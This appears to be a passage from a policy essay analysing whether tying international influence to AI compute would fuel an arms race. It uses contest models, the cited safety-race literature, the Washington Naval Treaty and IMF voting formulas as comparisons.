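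The model ranks countries by how attractive they are to investors, and it relies on many contestable assumptions. Still, it suggests that a country's future share of compute depends heavily on ordinary matters such as grid connections and building permits. A fall in that share could reflect slower grid connections, even if the country's researchers and companies are as good as before.

### One data centre and three rankings

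Country shares also depend on how analysts decide which country a chip belongs to. Suppose companies in three countries each own and use chips at home: 150,000 H100-equivalents in the host country, 300,000 in the owner country and 250,000 in the tenant country. A company from the owner country then builds a data centre with another 200,000 in the host country and rents all of it to a company from the tenant country. Of the world total of 900,000, the host country now has the largest share by location (350,000), the owner country by ownership (500,000) and the tenant country by use (450,000).

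| Counted by | Host country | Owner country | Tenant country | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 350,000 | 300,000 | 250,000 | Host |
| Ownership | 150,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | Owner |
| Use | 150,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 | Tenant |

If each country reported the count that suited it best, the three totals would add up to 1.3 million chips, 44 percent more than exist. A count by chip supplier would produce another ranking. If a single American company designed all the chips, the United States would have a 100 percent share without hosting, owning or using any of them.

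Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam is probably a real case of one site that could be counted toward three countries. The land is Indonesian, the company is American, and ChinaTalk thinks the tenants are likely to be Chinese. One count can also change quickly while the others stay the same. When the Tencent lease was cancelled, Chinese companies lost 100,000 chips that they could expect to use, but neither the number of chips Oracle owned nor their location had to change.

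Published estimates for China differ widely, partly because analysts count different things.

| What analysts counted | China's figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of known clusters in China | 15 percent of the world | May 2025 |
| AI compute that ended up in China, including its own chips | About 10 percent of the world | Since 2022 |
| AI compute that Chinese customers own | Just over 5 percent of the world | Published April 2026 |
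| Production of AI chips | 1 to 4 percent of American production | 2025 |

The third figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and the last from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The dates and coverage differ as well, so the gap between 15 and 5 percent doesn't show how much China's position has changed.

Counting compute by who uses it gives China a larger share than most of these. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two estimates that include smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. One researcher added up every known source of supply, and another worked back from what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. They independently arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly 19 percent of the world's 15 million in January 2026, although the world total was probably larger by the time of the estimates.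 Despite the close agreement, the newsletter presents the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

Each count is useful for a different question. Location matters to a government that wants to tax or inspect a data centre, and ownership matters when a lease is up for renewal. The compute a country's companies use is the best guide to what they can build this year, but it is also the easiest for them to lose if its owner is under a rival government. A single ranking would have to use one of these counts, or combine them with weights that nobody has a good way to set.

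### Idle chips and missing records

A count of chips also includes those not in use. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026, pending permission to enter mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports.

In H100-equivalents, the stockpile is more than a fifth of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's researchers estimated for all of China. An analyst counting sales to Chinese buyers might include it, while one counting working clusters would leave it out. Either choice could be reasonable, since the chips are idle now but could be running within months if Beijing changed its mind.

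Power shortages can have the same effect. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's biggest problem was electricity, not a surplus of compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that chips could end up in warehouses if delivery dates are fixed in advance and the power isn't ready.

Governments haven't published figures that would settle these questions. Even the Federal Reserve relied on a private research group for its comparison of countries. ChinaTalk complains that such an important number shouldn't take so much guesswork, and hopes that the US government has a better secret estimate. ChinaTalk also wants cloud companies to identify their customers so that officials can see who uses which chips. Until somebody collects such records, a rule that gave countries influence in proportion to their compute would depend on estimates that each country could plausibly dispute.

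### What sovereign compute is for

Many governments have concluded from this that they need their own compute. The EU has promised up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each, and France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments in AI. Britain offers cheaper electricity and faster planning approval in its AI Growth Zones. The EU's plan has moved slowly. The European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in gigafactories in June 2025, but a year later it still had not issued its formal call for proposals. OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by that December.

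Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, written in mid-2025, argues that most such programmes don't have a clear purpose. He describes four that would make sense for some countries:

1. Running particular AI services at home because they are confidential, too important to interrupt or in need of very fast replies. Examples include software that manages a power grid.
2. Running all of the country's AI services at home.
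3. Training specialised models, for instance on military or confidential industrial data.
4. Training frontier models.

The first is fairly modest, though it needs very secure data centres and a forecast of how much capacity the country will need. The second would protect against a sudden loss of service, but its cost would be high and unpredictable, and the country would still have to import new chips and models. Leicht therefore sees it as a small gain in independence. The fourth requires enormous amounts of compute and some of the world's best researchers. When he wrote, every ambitious attempt to catch up with the leading developers had failed, except possibly xAI's.

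Leicht thinks it is a mistake for a government to buy chips before choosing a purpose for them, because different purposes need different equipment. A specialised training run may need a small number of the newest chips, while older or cheaper ones can handle many everyday services. The security a country needs also depends on whether it hopes to run closed foreign models, whose developers will want protection against theft.

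#### Becoming an exporter

Beyond these domestic aims, a country could try to become what Leicht calls an "AI oil power" and rent compute to the rest of the world. It could profit directly, restrict supply to raise prices, or rescue a large economy that had fallen behind and needed compute quickly. In a serious conflict between the United States and China, it could threaten to change sides and take its compute with it.

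Size is the main obstacle. Leicht takes as a rough guide the 5 percent or so of world oil production that a major oil power had in the 2010s. He thought the Emirates might reach 5 to 10 percent of global compute in the best case, while the EU's gigafactories and France's plans together would reach perhaps 2 percent. Most of the projects he examined aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.7 to 3.3 percent of a world total of 15 million. If that total grew 2.6-fold in a year, in line with recent growth in plain 8-bit compute, even the largest of these projects would fall to 1.3 percent.

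The war in Iran has also made the Emirates' best case look less certain than it did in 2025. If the war lasted long enough to delay construction by a year and raise insurance and building costs, the Emirates would fall from first to sixth in the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Leicht may be too pessimistic about compute as a business. He expects middle powers with expensive electricity to lose customers to the Gulf states and the big cloud companies. But in the Carnegie model, a delay of a year and a half, roughly the gap between Germany and the United States, would reduce an American data centre's value by only about 8 percent. So a slow country could still have profitable data centres as long as demand stays strong. This doesn't support the claim about power, since foreign companies would probably own many of the data centres and the host country's share would be too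 small to affect the market.

#### Trading compute for access

Tom Reed, summarising an interview with Leicht, reports a more constructive strategy in which middle powers would join the American-led supply chain and contribute what they do well, including data centres. In return, they could negotiate "compute-for-access" deals. If the United States restricted access anyway, their only real protection would be to build a frontier model together. Leicht estimates this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay, and doubts it will happen.

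A compute-for-access deal seems a more realistic aim for a middle power than a place in the rankings, because the country gets something specific in return for its land and electricity. But the deal would be hard to enforce. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that AI systems need frequent updates to stay competitive. A developer could therefore pressure the host by leaving the old model running and withholding the next one. The host could threaten to cut the power, but this would work only if the developer couldn't easily move its work to another country.

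## How rewarding compute can lead to an arms race

If compute brought influence, through a formal rule or just through the habit of ranking countries by it, states and companies would have a reason to build more of it than they otherwise need. The argument that this leads to an arms race runs as follows:

1. An actor's influence depends on how much compute it has relative to everyone else.
2. Each actor can therefore gain influence by adding compute while the others stand still.
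3. The others lose influence when it does so, and add compute to win it back.
4. Once everyone has responded, the shares are close to where they started.
5. The actors have used up money, chips and electricity for almost no change in influence, and may have taken less care because they were in a hurry.

A simple model from economics shows how much actors would spend if this were right, but determining whether they would also take less care requires a different kind of model.

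### A contest between two states

Suppose two states compete for influence worth V in total, and each receives a share of it equal to its share of their combined compute. A unit of compute costs k. If one state owns c₁ units and its rival owns c₂, the first state's gain after paying for its chips is

V × c₁ / (c₁ + c₂) − k × c₁

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who studied how much people waste on lobbying for favours. Suppose, for illustration, that V is $400 billion and each state starts with $50 billion worth of chips. If one state buys another $10 billion of chips, its share rises from 50 to 54.5 percent, a gain worth about $18 billion, which is more than the chips cost. But the other state can then spend $10 billion too and win back the same $18 billion. Both are then $10 billion poorer, and each still has half of the influence.

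They keep buying until an extra dollar of chips brings only a dollar of influence. One more unit of compute adds V × c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)² to the first state's influence. Setting this equal to k, with both states owning the same amount c, gives

c = V / 4k

Each state therefore spends V/4, or $100 billion, and still holds half of the influence. That half is worth $200 billion, so the states spend half of the value they are competing for.

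The price of chips doesn't affect how much the states spend. If the price halves, each state buys twice as many chips because its rival does too.

The rule for sharing influence matters much more. If only a fraction a of influence depends on compute and the rest is fixed, each state spends aV/4. If shares depend on the square root of compute, an extra chip changes them half as much, so spending halves. If they depend on the square of compute, which gives the larger owner a disproportionate share, spending doubles and each state spends as much as it expected to gain. More competitors also make the contest more wasteful. With n equal states, each spends V(n − 1)/n², so ten states would together spend 90 percent of V.

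| How the influence is shared (V = $400 billion) | Spending per state | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, by compute | $100 billion | $200 billion |
| Two states, a quarter by compute and the rest fixed | $25 billion | $50 billion |
| Two states, by the square root of compute | $50 billion | $100 billion |
| Two states, by the square of compute | $200 billion | $400 billion |
| Ten states, by compute | $36 billion | $360 billion |
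| Fixed shares | None | None |

With fixed shares, nobody can gain influence by buying chips, though states may still have other reasons to buy them.

### What the model leaves out

The model relies on simplifying assumptions that are not quite true. It assumes that both states value influence equally, pay the same price for chips and can afford as many as they want. It also assumes that they choose once, at the same time, and that chips have no other use.

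States deal with each other for decades, so they have a chance to cooperate. If both agreed to hold only $10 billion of chips, each would keep half of the influence and be $90 billion better off than in the contest. But a low level is cheap to overtake. A state that raised its stock to about $53 billion before the other could respond would have 84 percent of the influence, and would gain about $93 billion by breaking the agreement. Restraint is therefore possible only if each state can detect a build-up early enough to respond.

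The model also leaves out harm to other people. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (Bakhtiarifard, Tözün et al., 2026) estimates that training one large Meta model in the United States caused 8,930 tonnes of carbon emissions, and that the same run would have caused 750 tonnes in Sweden and 14,737 in India. A state competing for influence would have no reason to care about the difference, since a chip counts the same toward its influence wherever the electricity comes from.

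Nobody knows what influence over AI is worth in dollars, or how much of it depends on compute. The European Union regulates the leading American developers despite its small share of compute, which suggests that a is well below 1. The model can show which rules would encourage more building, but it can't predict how much anyone will spend.

### Why a race can make AI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at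 e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the chance of disaster with n teams is

1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if that is negative. With µ = 1 and full enmity, this gives 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces it to zero. These figures come from a very stylised race with a single winner, so only the directions are worth taking seriously.

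Weighting influence by compute would plausibly raise enmity. States would have more reason to mind falling behind in AI if it also meant losing votes on how the world governs AI. An institution that guaranteed every member a say, regardless of its compute, would lower the stakes.

A rule that rewards owning chips rewards training models quickly only indirectly. A state could spend all its computing time on safety research and keep its vote. But a state with $100 billion of chips has already paid most of the cost of a large training run, so its rivals have to plan for the possibility that it will start one.

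A close race may also be harder to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two states that can either pause the development of superintelligence or race towards it with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is most likely to be the only stable outcome when the states are almost equally capable, since either could win by cutting corners. A contest for compute between states with similar costs pushes them towards near-equal capability.

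Their main, more hopeful conclusion is that pausing serves each state's own interests if losing control of AI would be bad enough compared with the benefits of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also makes a pause easier. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, but the logic of the model doesn't depend on either fact.

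#### How much of the speed comes from competition

Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the paper's scenario, three AI companies compete for commercial leadership while AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months if the companies race, but would last 69 months if they were all subject to a common limit on the share of compute that goes to research.

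The companies in this model race because each wants to win the prize and each bears only part of the risk that its speed creates for everyone. Removing the prize first closes over 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and coordination, but that figure depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes. The average over both orders is 65 percent.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Gan assumed that racing companies put half of their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that share. The model therefore shows only that competition could explain such a speed. Gan also started from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25 percent instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average.

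A more robust lesson is that safety rules can leave the incentive to race unchanged. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. As Gan points out, each company still gains as much from speeding up as it did before. In the model, requiring every company to spend a quarter of its compute on safety lowers the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common limit on research.

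#### Talking about a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both a real race and the belief in one could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. Compute rankings fit easily into talk of a race because they look like a scoreboard.

Some evidence suggests that companies use the idea of a race to resist regulation. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, the supposed race with China was a key argument against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes an essay in which the investor Marc Andreessen opposed AI safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. Bills fail for many reasons,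 so it is hard to say how much difference these arguments made.

### Why institutions suffer

An international body that governs AI needs inspectors, technical staff and members who trust its procedures. These benefit everyone, whereas chips bring influence only to their owner. When two states hold $50 billion of chips each in the contest above, another dollar of chips brings a state influence worth two dollars. Spending that dollar on shared inspectors would be as good for the state only if it bought at least two dollars' worth of safety for that state, and its rivals would enjoy much of the benefit without paying.

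Votes based on compute would also go out of date quickly. If a state with 20 percent of the world's compute stopped building while everyone else's stock grew 2.6-fold in a year, as the world total recently did, it would end the year with less than 9 percent. The body would have to recount often, and members would have a reason to buy chips before each count and to argue for the counting method that favored them. Members whose voting weight had fallen might also see less reason to respect the new majority's decisions.

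Freezing the influence weights at their levels on a past date would end the yearly race for compute without causing a rush to buy chips before the freeze, but the body would need reliable figures for that date.

Poorer countries would get almost nothing from the arrangement. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues note that Africa is largely missing from the list of the world's 500 leading public supercomputers. A country with a thousandth of the world's compute would have practically no vote, even if it spent heavily to double its compute. It would still have to accept inspections and follow rules that others had written.

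Such countries matter to enforcement out of proportion to their compute. Chinese companies rent large clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia, and a developer determined to evade the rules could look for a host country with little stake in them. A compute-weighted body would have to secure these countries' cooperation in some other way, such as by offering access to chips.

It is reasonable to argue that large owners of compute should have more say, because an agreement about large clusters would achieve little without the states that have them, and those states may refuse to join a body that can easily outvote them. But a guaranteed seat or a fixed veto would address this concern without rewarding states for building more compute. MIRI's draft treaty does this for the United States and China, though the chance that other states will later gain a seat brings back some of the incentive to build.

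#### Agreements that weaken as compute grows

More compute can also undermine an agreement to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause between two states, one of them six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. But compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower secretly resumed development, the faster it would catch up. If it resumed in the 24th month, it would need less than 6 months.

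The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs closer, more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the pause fails after about 19 months because monitoring becomes too expensive. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to about 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never works. These figures depend on assumed payoffs and on compute doubling every six months, but the mechanism seems sound.

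Giving members more votes for more compute would make this worse, because they would keep buying chips during the pause. If the follower had as much compute as the leader at the start, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring the follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

#### Rewarding conduct instead

An institution could reward members for following safety rules. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and punishments in a model of a race where ignoring safety makes development faster. If ignoring safety doubles the speed and the risk of disaster is between 50 and 83 percent, reckless developers prevail, although everyone would be better off with safe development. When the risk is higher, developers do better by being cautious. When it is lower, the benefits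 of speed outweigh the risk in the model, even for society.

That last result would not apply to a global catastrophe, because in this model a disaster harms only the developer who took the risk. The comparison of incentives is more useful. Punishing reckless developers can make the race safer, but it can also hold back innovation when the danger is low. Helping careful developers move faster avoids this problem.

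Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, suggests something similar for states. Countries that accepted more transparency would get better access to advanced technology, including scarce chips. Compute would then be a reward for good conduct, whereas compute-weighted voting gives a country influence for its compute however it behaves. The countries that control the chip supply would have to give up some of their freedom to refuse sales, which Frazier acknowledges would be the hardest part.

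### How strong the evidence is

No institution allocates votes by compute, so nobody can observe the effects of such a rule directly. Showing that states are already in a compute arms race would require evidence that they build computing capacity because their rivals do, but the evidence so far mostly shows that they are building it at the same time.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues list several large commitments made within a single year: in China, a $52 billion three-year plan by Alibaba, an $11 billion technology fund at a state-owned bank, and an $8 billion national AI fund; and in the European Union, €20 billion for AI gigafactories. They compare this with the nuclear arms race because countries are adding capacity even where its immediate purpose is unclear. They see AI sovereignty, a country's ability to develop and control its own AI, as one cause.

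The list is consistent with an arms race, but it would look much the same if everyone had instead responded to the success of ChatGPT. The paper argues for a position and doesn't test this alternative. Its point about unclear purposes is better evidence of an arms race, and it agrees with Leicht's finding that many governments buy chips before deciding how to use them. Either a desire for status or poor planning could explain that.

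Frazier describes more specifically how one state's policy provokes another's. "Strong" AI sovereignty means complete domestic control over data, compute, talent and energy, while "weak" sovereignty lets trusted allies control some of them. Many countries were content with weak sovereignty until the United States proposed rationing chips through the Diffusion Rule. Frazier worries that countries' attempts to protect themselves will reduce cooperation and thereby create the hostile world they all feared.

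This is plausible, but it describes a race driven by fear of dependence. A country that worries about losing its supply can stop building once it has enough compute of its own, whereas a country that wants a larger share can never stop, because its target moves whenever someone else builds. Fixed voting rights would help with the race for share but do almost nothing about the fear of dependence.

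The recent rise in the American share of new compute also conflicts with the idea that shares barely move. Rivals have not kept up, partly because the United States restricts China's purchases. The equal contest describes what happens between actors with similar means, which the two largest powers don't currently have.

### The commercial motive

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to a few American companies that expect to make money from it. According to Bakhtiarifard and colleagues, private investment in AI in the United States reached $109.1 billion in 2024, nearly 12 times China's and 24 times Britain's. This figure covers all private AI investment and predates much of the recent construction, so it is only a rough guide to spending on chips. Still, it was several times the €20 billion that the EU plans to invest in its gigafactories over multiple years. States' desire for votes or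 status therefore doesn't explain most of the boom.

The contest model can show how much influence would add to this commercial demand. Suppose two states each have $1 trillion of chips because their companies find them profitable. If influence is still worth $400 billion, another dollar of chips adds

$400 billion / (4 × $1 trillion) = 10 cents

of influence. Compute-weighted votes would then work like a 10 percent subsidy on extra chips. That might lead to noticeably more building, but commerce would still decide most of it. The extra chips would also be less wasteful than in the basic model, since they could do useful work.

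The motive to buy chips for influence is stronger for a state that has few of them. If the world has $1 trillion of chips and a state owns 5 percent of them, another dollar of chips brings it influence worth 38 cents. A state that owns 75 percent gets only 10 cents. So compute-weighted influence would probably distort the plans of middle powers more than those of the United States, provided the middle powers could afford to take part. Their sovereign compute programmes already have the weakest commercial case.

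Commercial motives can also lead to a race. In Gan's model, companies compete for commercial leadership and go much faster than they would under a common rule. Businesses also benefit when governments think in terms of national rivalry. The AI Now Institute says that Nvidia coined the term "sovereign AI" and argues that chipmakers want governments as customers in case demand from the large cloud companies falls. A rule that gave states more say for buying more chips would greatly benefit Nvidia.

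### Whether a shared measure could calm rivals

Rivals who overestimate each other may build in response to a threat that doesn't exist. An agreed count of compute could prevent this. It might also stop a weaker state from overestimating its own strength and taking risks it would later regret.

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when the teams know each other's capabilities. Two teams that learn they are almost equal will both cut back on safety, because a small gain in speed could decide the race. The chance of disaster also rises to 67 percent if each team knows only its own capability, so preventing rivals from learning about each other wouldn't necessarily help.

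Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two companies can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced company gets ahead of that research. Both companies race if the risk is low and hold back out of self-interest if it is high, while either outcome is possible in between. Holding back is harder when companies can hide their newest systems, because one can build a larger lead before the other finds out.

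The models disagree mainly because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can respond to what they see. States that will deal with each other for decades are more like the companies, so a shared measure would probably do more good than harm. The exception is a short final sprint, when there is no time to respond.

Compute is only a partial measure of strength, since a rival may have better methods or an unreleased model. States could exchange inventories of chips or declare large training runs in advance without basing votes or other influence on the numbers. If influence depended on the numbers, states would have a reason to inflate them.

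### Chip controls as brake and provocation

Export controls raise the cost of compute for a rival. In the contest model, suppose that they double it. Solving the equations again with costs k₁ and k₂ gives the spending of each state as

V × k₁k₂ / (k₁ + k₂)² = 2V/9

or about $89 billion. The restricted state ends up with 56 percent fewer chips than before and a third of the influence. The state that imposed the controls buys 11 percent fewer chips too, because its rival is less of a threat. On these assumptions, controls slow the race on both sides.

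They also give the restricted state a strong reason to escape them. After paying for its chips, it is left with about $44 billion of influence instead of $100 billion. It would therefore pay up to $56 billion for its own supply chain if that made its chips as cheap as its rival's. Both states would then go back to spending $100 billion on chips.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues describe the same sequence in a hypothetical case. A producer that faces export restrictions slows down and pays more at first, then invests in its own factories and expertise. They expect the producer to remain partly dependent on the countries that imposed the restrictions. China's efforts to replace American chips broadly follow this pattern, but China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began, so the controls are not the only cause.

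Whether controls make AI safer also depends on what the leader does with the extra time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a comfortable lead sometimes lets a state pause while its rival keeps racing. But a rival that fears catastrophe less may see the pause as a chance to overtake, so the leader would need to keep watching that rival. The United States, which wants to keep its lead, has not offered to pause.

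## How other institutions have measured and divided power

Governments have measured power by a material asset before without always starting a race. In 1922 the leading naval powers stopped a naval arms race by agreeing to limits based on the weight of their battleships. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, has given larger economies more votes since 1944, but probably no government pursues growth to get those votes. These cases help show which features of compute-weighted voting would encourage building more compute and which rules could avoid that.

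### Capping battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning or building larger fleets. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop at once and named the ships that each should scrap. The Washington Naval Treaty followed three months later and limited each navy's total tonnage of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. The text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire and 315,000 for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy could keep up to 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, none of the five could start a new capital ship for ten years.

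Under the treaty, the three largest navies agreed to scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, according to *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023). Finance ministers cut defence budgets, and for about five years the treaty seemed to work very well.

All three governments wanted to save money. Britain's economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921, and the head of Japan's navy thought his country was "simply not up to" competing with the United States. President Harding privately promised a naval race if the talks failed. Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018) points out that Japan got 60 percent of America's tonnage with a GDP 18 percent the size of America's, so it did much better under the ratio than it would have in an unrestricted race. Japan had wanted 70 percent but accepted 60 in exchange for a ban on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific.

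Even battleships were hard to measure fairly. American ships needed more fuel to cross the Pacific, so a measure that included fuel would have left less of the American allowance for guns and armour. The negotiators invented "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water, and no ship ever sailed in that condition. Japan later cheated on its reported tonnages. Naval Gazing estimates that a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent extra weight before the fraud became obvious.

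The cut-off date was also disputed. Hughes wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a battleship it had commissioned weeks earlier and paid for partly with schoolchildren's donations. Japan kept the ship and scrapped older ones instead. In return, the United States finished two more battleships and Britain built two new ones. A body that fixed compute shares as of a certain date would probably hear similar arguments about nearly complete clusters.

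### How building moved to other ships

The treaty didn't limit the number of warships of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, more than the United States or Japan would accept, so the negotiators gave up on limiting the total. *Treaty Cruiser*, a reference article from GlobalSecurity, describes the size limit as both a ceiling and a floor for later designs. Navies had little reason to build a smaller cruiser when a larger one was allowed, and a new race to build cruisers began.

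The cruiser race was milder than the battleship race it replaced. In the mid-1920s the US Congress authorised eight large cruisers but funded only two, according to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute.

Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limits, in the same 5:5:3 ratio. But the navies had nearly filled their battleship allowances and had hardly any carriers, so a carrier was one of the few large ships they could still build. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, think this did much to encourage navies to build carriers. The treaty had restricted battleships most tightly, and they soon became less important than carriers. A cap on the size of training runs could have the same weakness if developers get more of their capability from inference.

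Governments tried and failed to limit cruisers at a conference in Geneva in 1927. The United States wanted fewer, larger cruisers with 8-inch guns, while Britain wanted more, smaller ones with 6-inch guns. Equal tonnage would not have meant equal strength, so the Americans sought a "yardstick" to compare the two, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939*. H100-equivalents are a similar attempt to compare different chips.

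The London treaty of 1930 finally limited cruisers, partly because its terms produced several ratios and each government could present a different one to its public. Japan could have almost 70 percent of America's tonnage in smaller warships overall, but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. The United States agreed to build its last heavy cruisers slowly, so Japan's ratio in that class would be about 72 percent in 1935 and fall only afterwards.

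### Why the limits ended

Many Japanese admirals were dissatisfied because they considered a full 70 percent necessary for the empire's honour as well as its safety. Prime Minister Hamaguchi got the London treaty approved over their objections, and was shot six weeks later. Opponents of the treaties gradually took control of the navy. By 1935 Japan was demanding naval equality with Britain and the United States. They refused, and in January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference. The Washington limits expired at the end of that year.

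The U.S. Naval Institute's history argues that years of negotiation had turned the ratios into "measuring sticks of safety and status". It also cites Japan's invasion of Manchuria, its departure from the League of Nations, and a change in how governments saw military spending. They had considered it a waste in the 1920s, but during the Depression they found that it could revive their economies. Maurer and Maurer put more weight on American politics. In their account, Japan had accepted the limits because it believed the United States would otherwise outbuild it, and by the 1930s Japan's naval leaders no longer believed this.

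Status was therefore only one cause, but it is the one most relevant to compute. A fixed ratio removes the reward for building, but it also creates a public ranking. Japan resented its rank even though the terms were generous for an economy of its size.

### Capping an asset and rewarding it

A state that built beyond its allowance under the Washington Naval Treaty broke the agreement and got no larger allowance, whereas compute-weighted voting would give a state more votes for building more compute.

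The naval ratios were based partly on the fleets that already existed, so countries gained from having built more ships earlier. Hughes's surprise announcement at least left them no time to build more before the negotiators set the ratios.

Finance ministers and taxpayers also wanted the treaty's limits, because battleships earned no money. A cap on compute would lack this advantage, since the companies that own most AI chips make money from them and would probably oppose a cap.

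### How the IMF weighs its members

The IMF gives each member a quota, which determines how much the member pays in and largely determines its votes. To guide these quotas, the IMF uses a formula with four variables, each measured as a share of the world total:

calculated share = (0.50 × Y + 0.30 × O + 0.15 × V + 0.05 × R)^0.95

Y is GDP, O is openness to trade and other international payments, V is how much a country's receipts and capital flows vary, and R is its international reserves. The results are then scaled to add up to 100 percent. The GDP figure is a compromise that gives 60 percent of the weight to GDP at market exchange rates and 40 percent to GDP at rates adjusted for local prices, which favour poorer countries.

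The exponent of 0.95 is a compression factor, meant to narrow the gap between large and small members. It does very little. Suppose two countries have raw shares of 80 and 20. Then

80^0.95 ≈ 64.3 and 20^0.95 ≈ 17.2

so their final shares are about 79 and 21 percent. Square roots, an exponent of 0.5, would give 67 and 33. In the contest between two equal states described earlier, the IMF's exponent would reduce each state's spending on compute from $100 billion to $95 billion.

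Every member also gets an equal share of the basic votes, which make up about 5 percent of the total. With 191 members, this guarantees even the poorest country some votes, but only about 0.026 percent of the total.

Changes to IMF quotas or to the IMF's founding agreement need 85 percent of the votes. The United States had 16.49 percent in September 2026, Japan 6.14 and China 6.08, according to HK01's *世行行長美國定、IMF總裁歐洲定 布雷頓森林體系裡中國拿到什麼* (2026), a column on China's place in the IMF and the World Bank. The United States is the only country with more than 15 percent, so only it can block such a change alone.

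#### Why these votes don't cause a race

Governments want economic growth for many other reasons, so the prospect of more votes adds little to their motivation. A country could try to gain votes by accumulating reserves, but reserves count for only 5 percent of the formula. If a country raised its share of world reserves from 2 to 4 percent, its calculated share would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point.

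It might not get even that, because votes don't automatically follow the formula. China produces about 17 percent of world GDP, more than four times as much as Japan, but has slightly fewer votes than Japan. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) reports that the IMF's latest quota increase, which members approved in 2023, would raise every quota by 50 percent without redistributing votes. The increase still hadn't taken effect in April 2026, according to Fitzgerald's *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop* (2026). The Business Times' *China’s funding of development institutions up sharply* explains that American and other Western officials have held back a realignment in China's favour, arguing that members don't agree on one and that China lacks transparency.

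The slow adjustment protects the IMF from a race but makes its votes look increasingly unfair. Members that benefit from old weights can block new ones. In spring 2026, members adopted principles for reform, including an open and merit-based choice of managing director. Ekeghe (2026), in *How Quiet Reform May Reshape IMF’s Leadership Selection Process*, describes this as a potential breakthrough, but the principles leave the distribution of votes unchanged.

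Tying votes to compute would be more likely to start a race than tying them to GDP, because compute can grow several times over in a year or two and a government can buy it directly. A body that recalculated votes from compute every year would also lack the slow adjustment of IMF votes.

### Votes by use, contribution or membership

*An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, compares many other voting rules. Forethought describes it as a rough research note that relied partly on conversations with language models, so some details may be wrong.

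| Body | Basis for votes | How a member can gain weight | Protection for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, satellite communications | Use of the system | Use it more | American share capped at 40 percent from 1973 |
| ITER, experimental fusion reactor | Contribution to the project | Contribute more, if every member agrees | Unanimity on the budget and many other matters |
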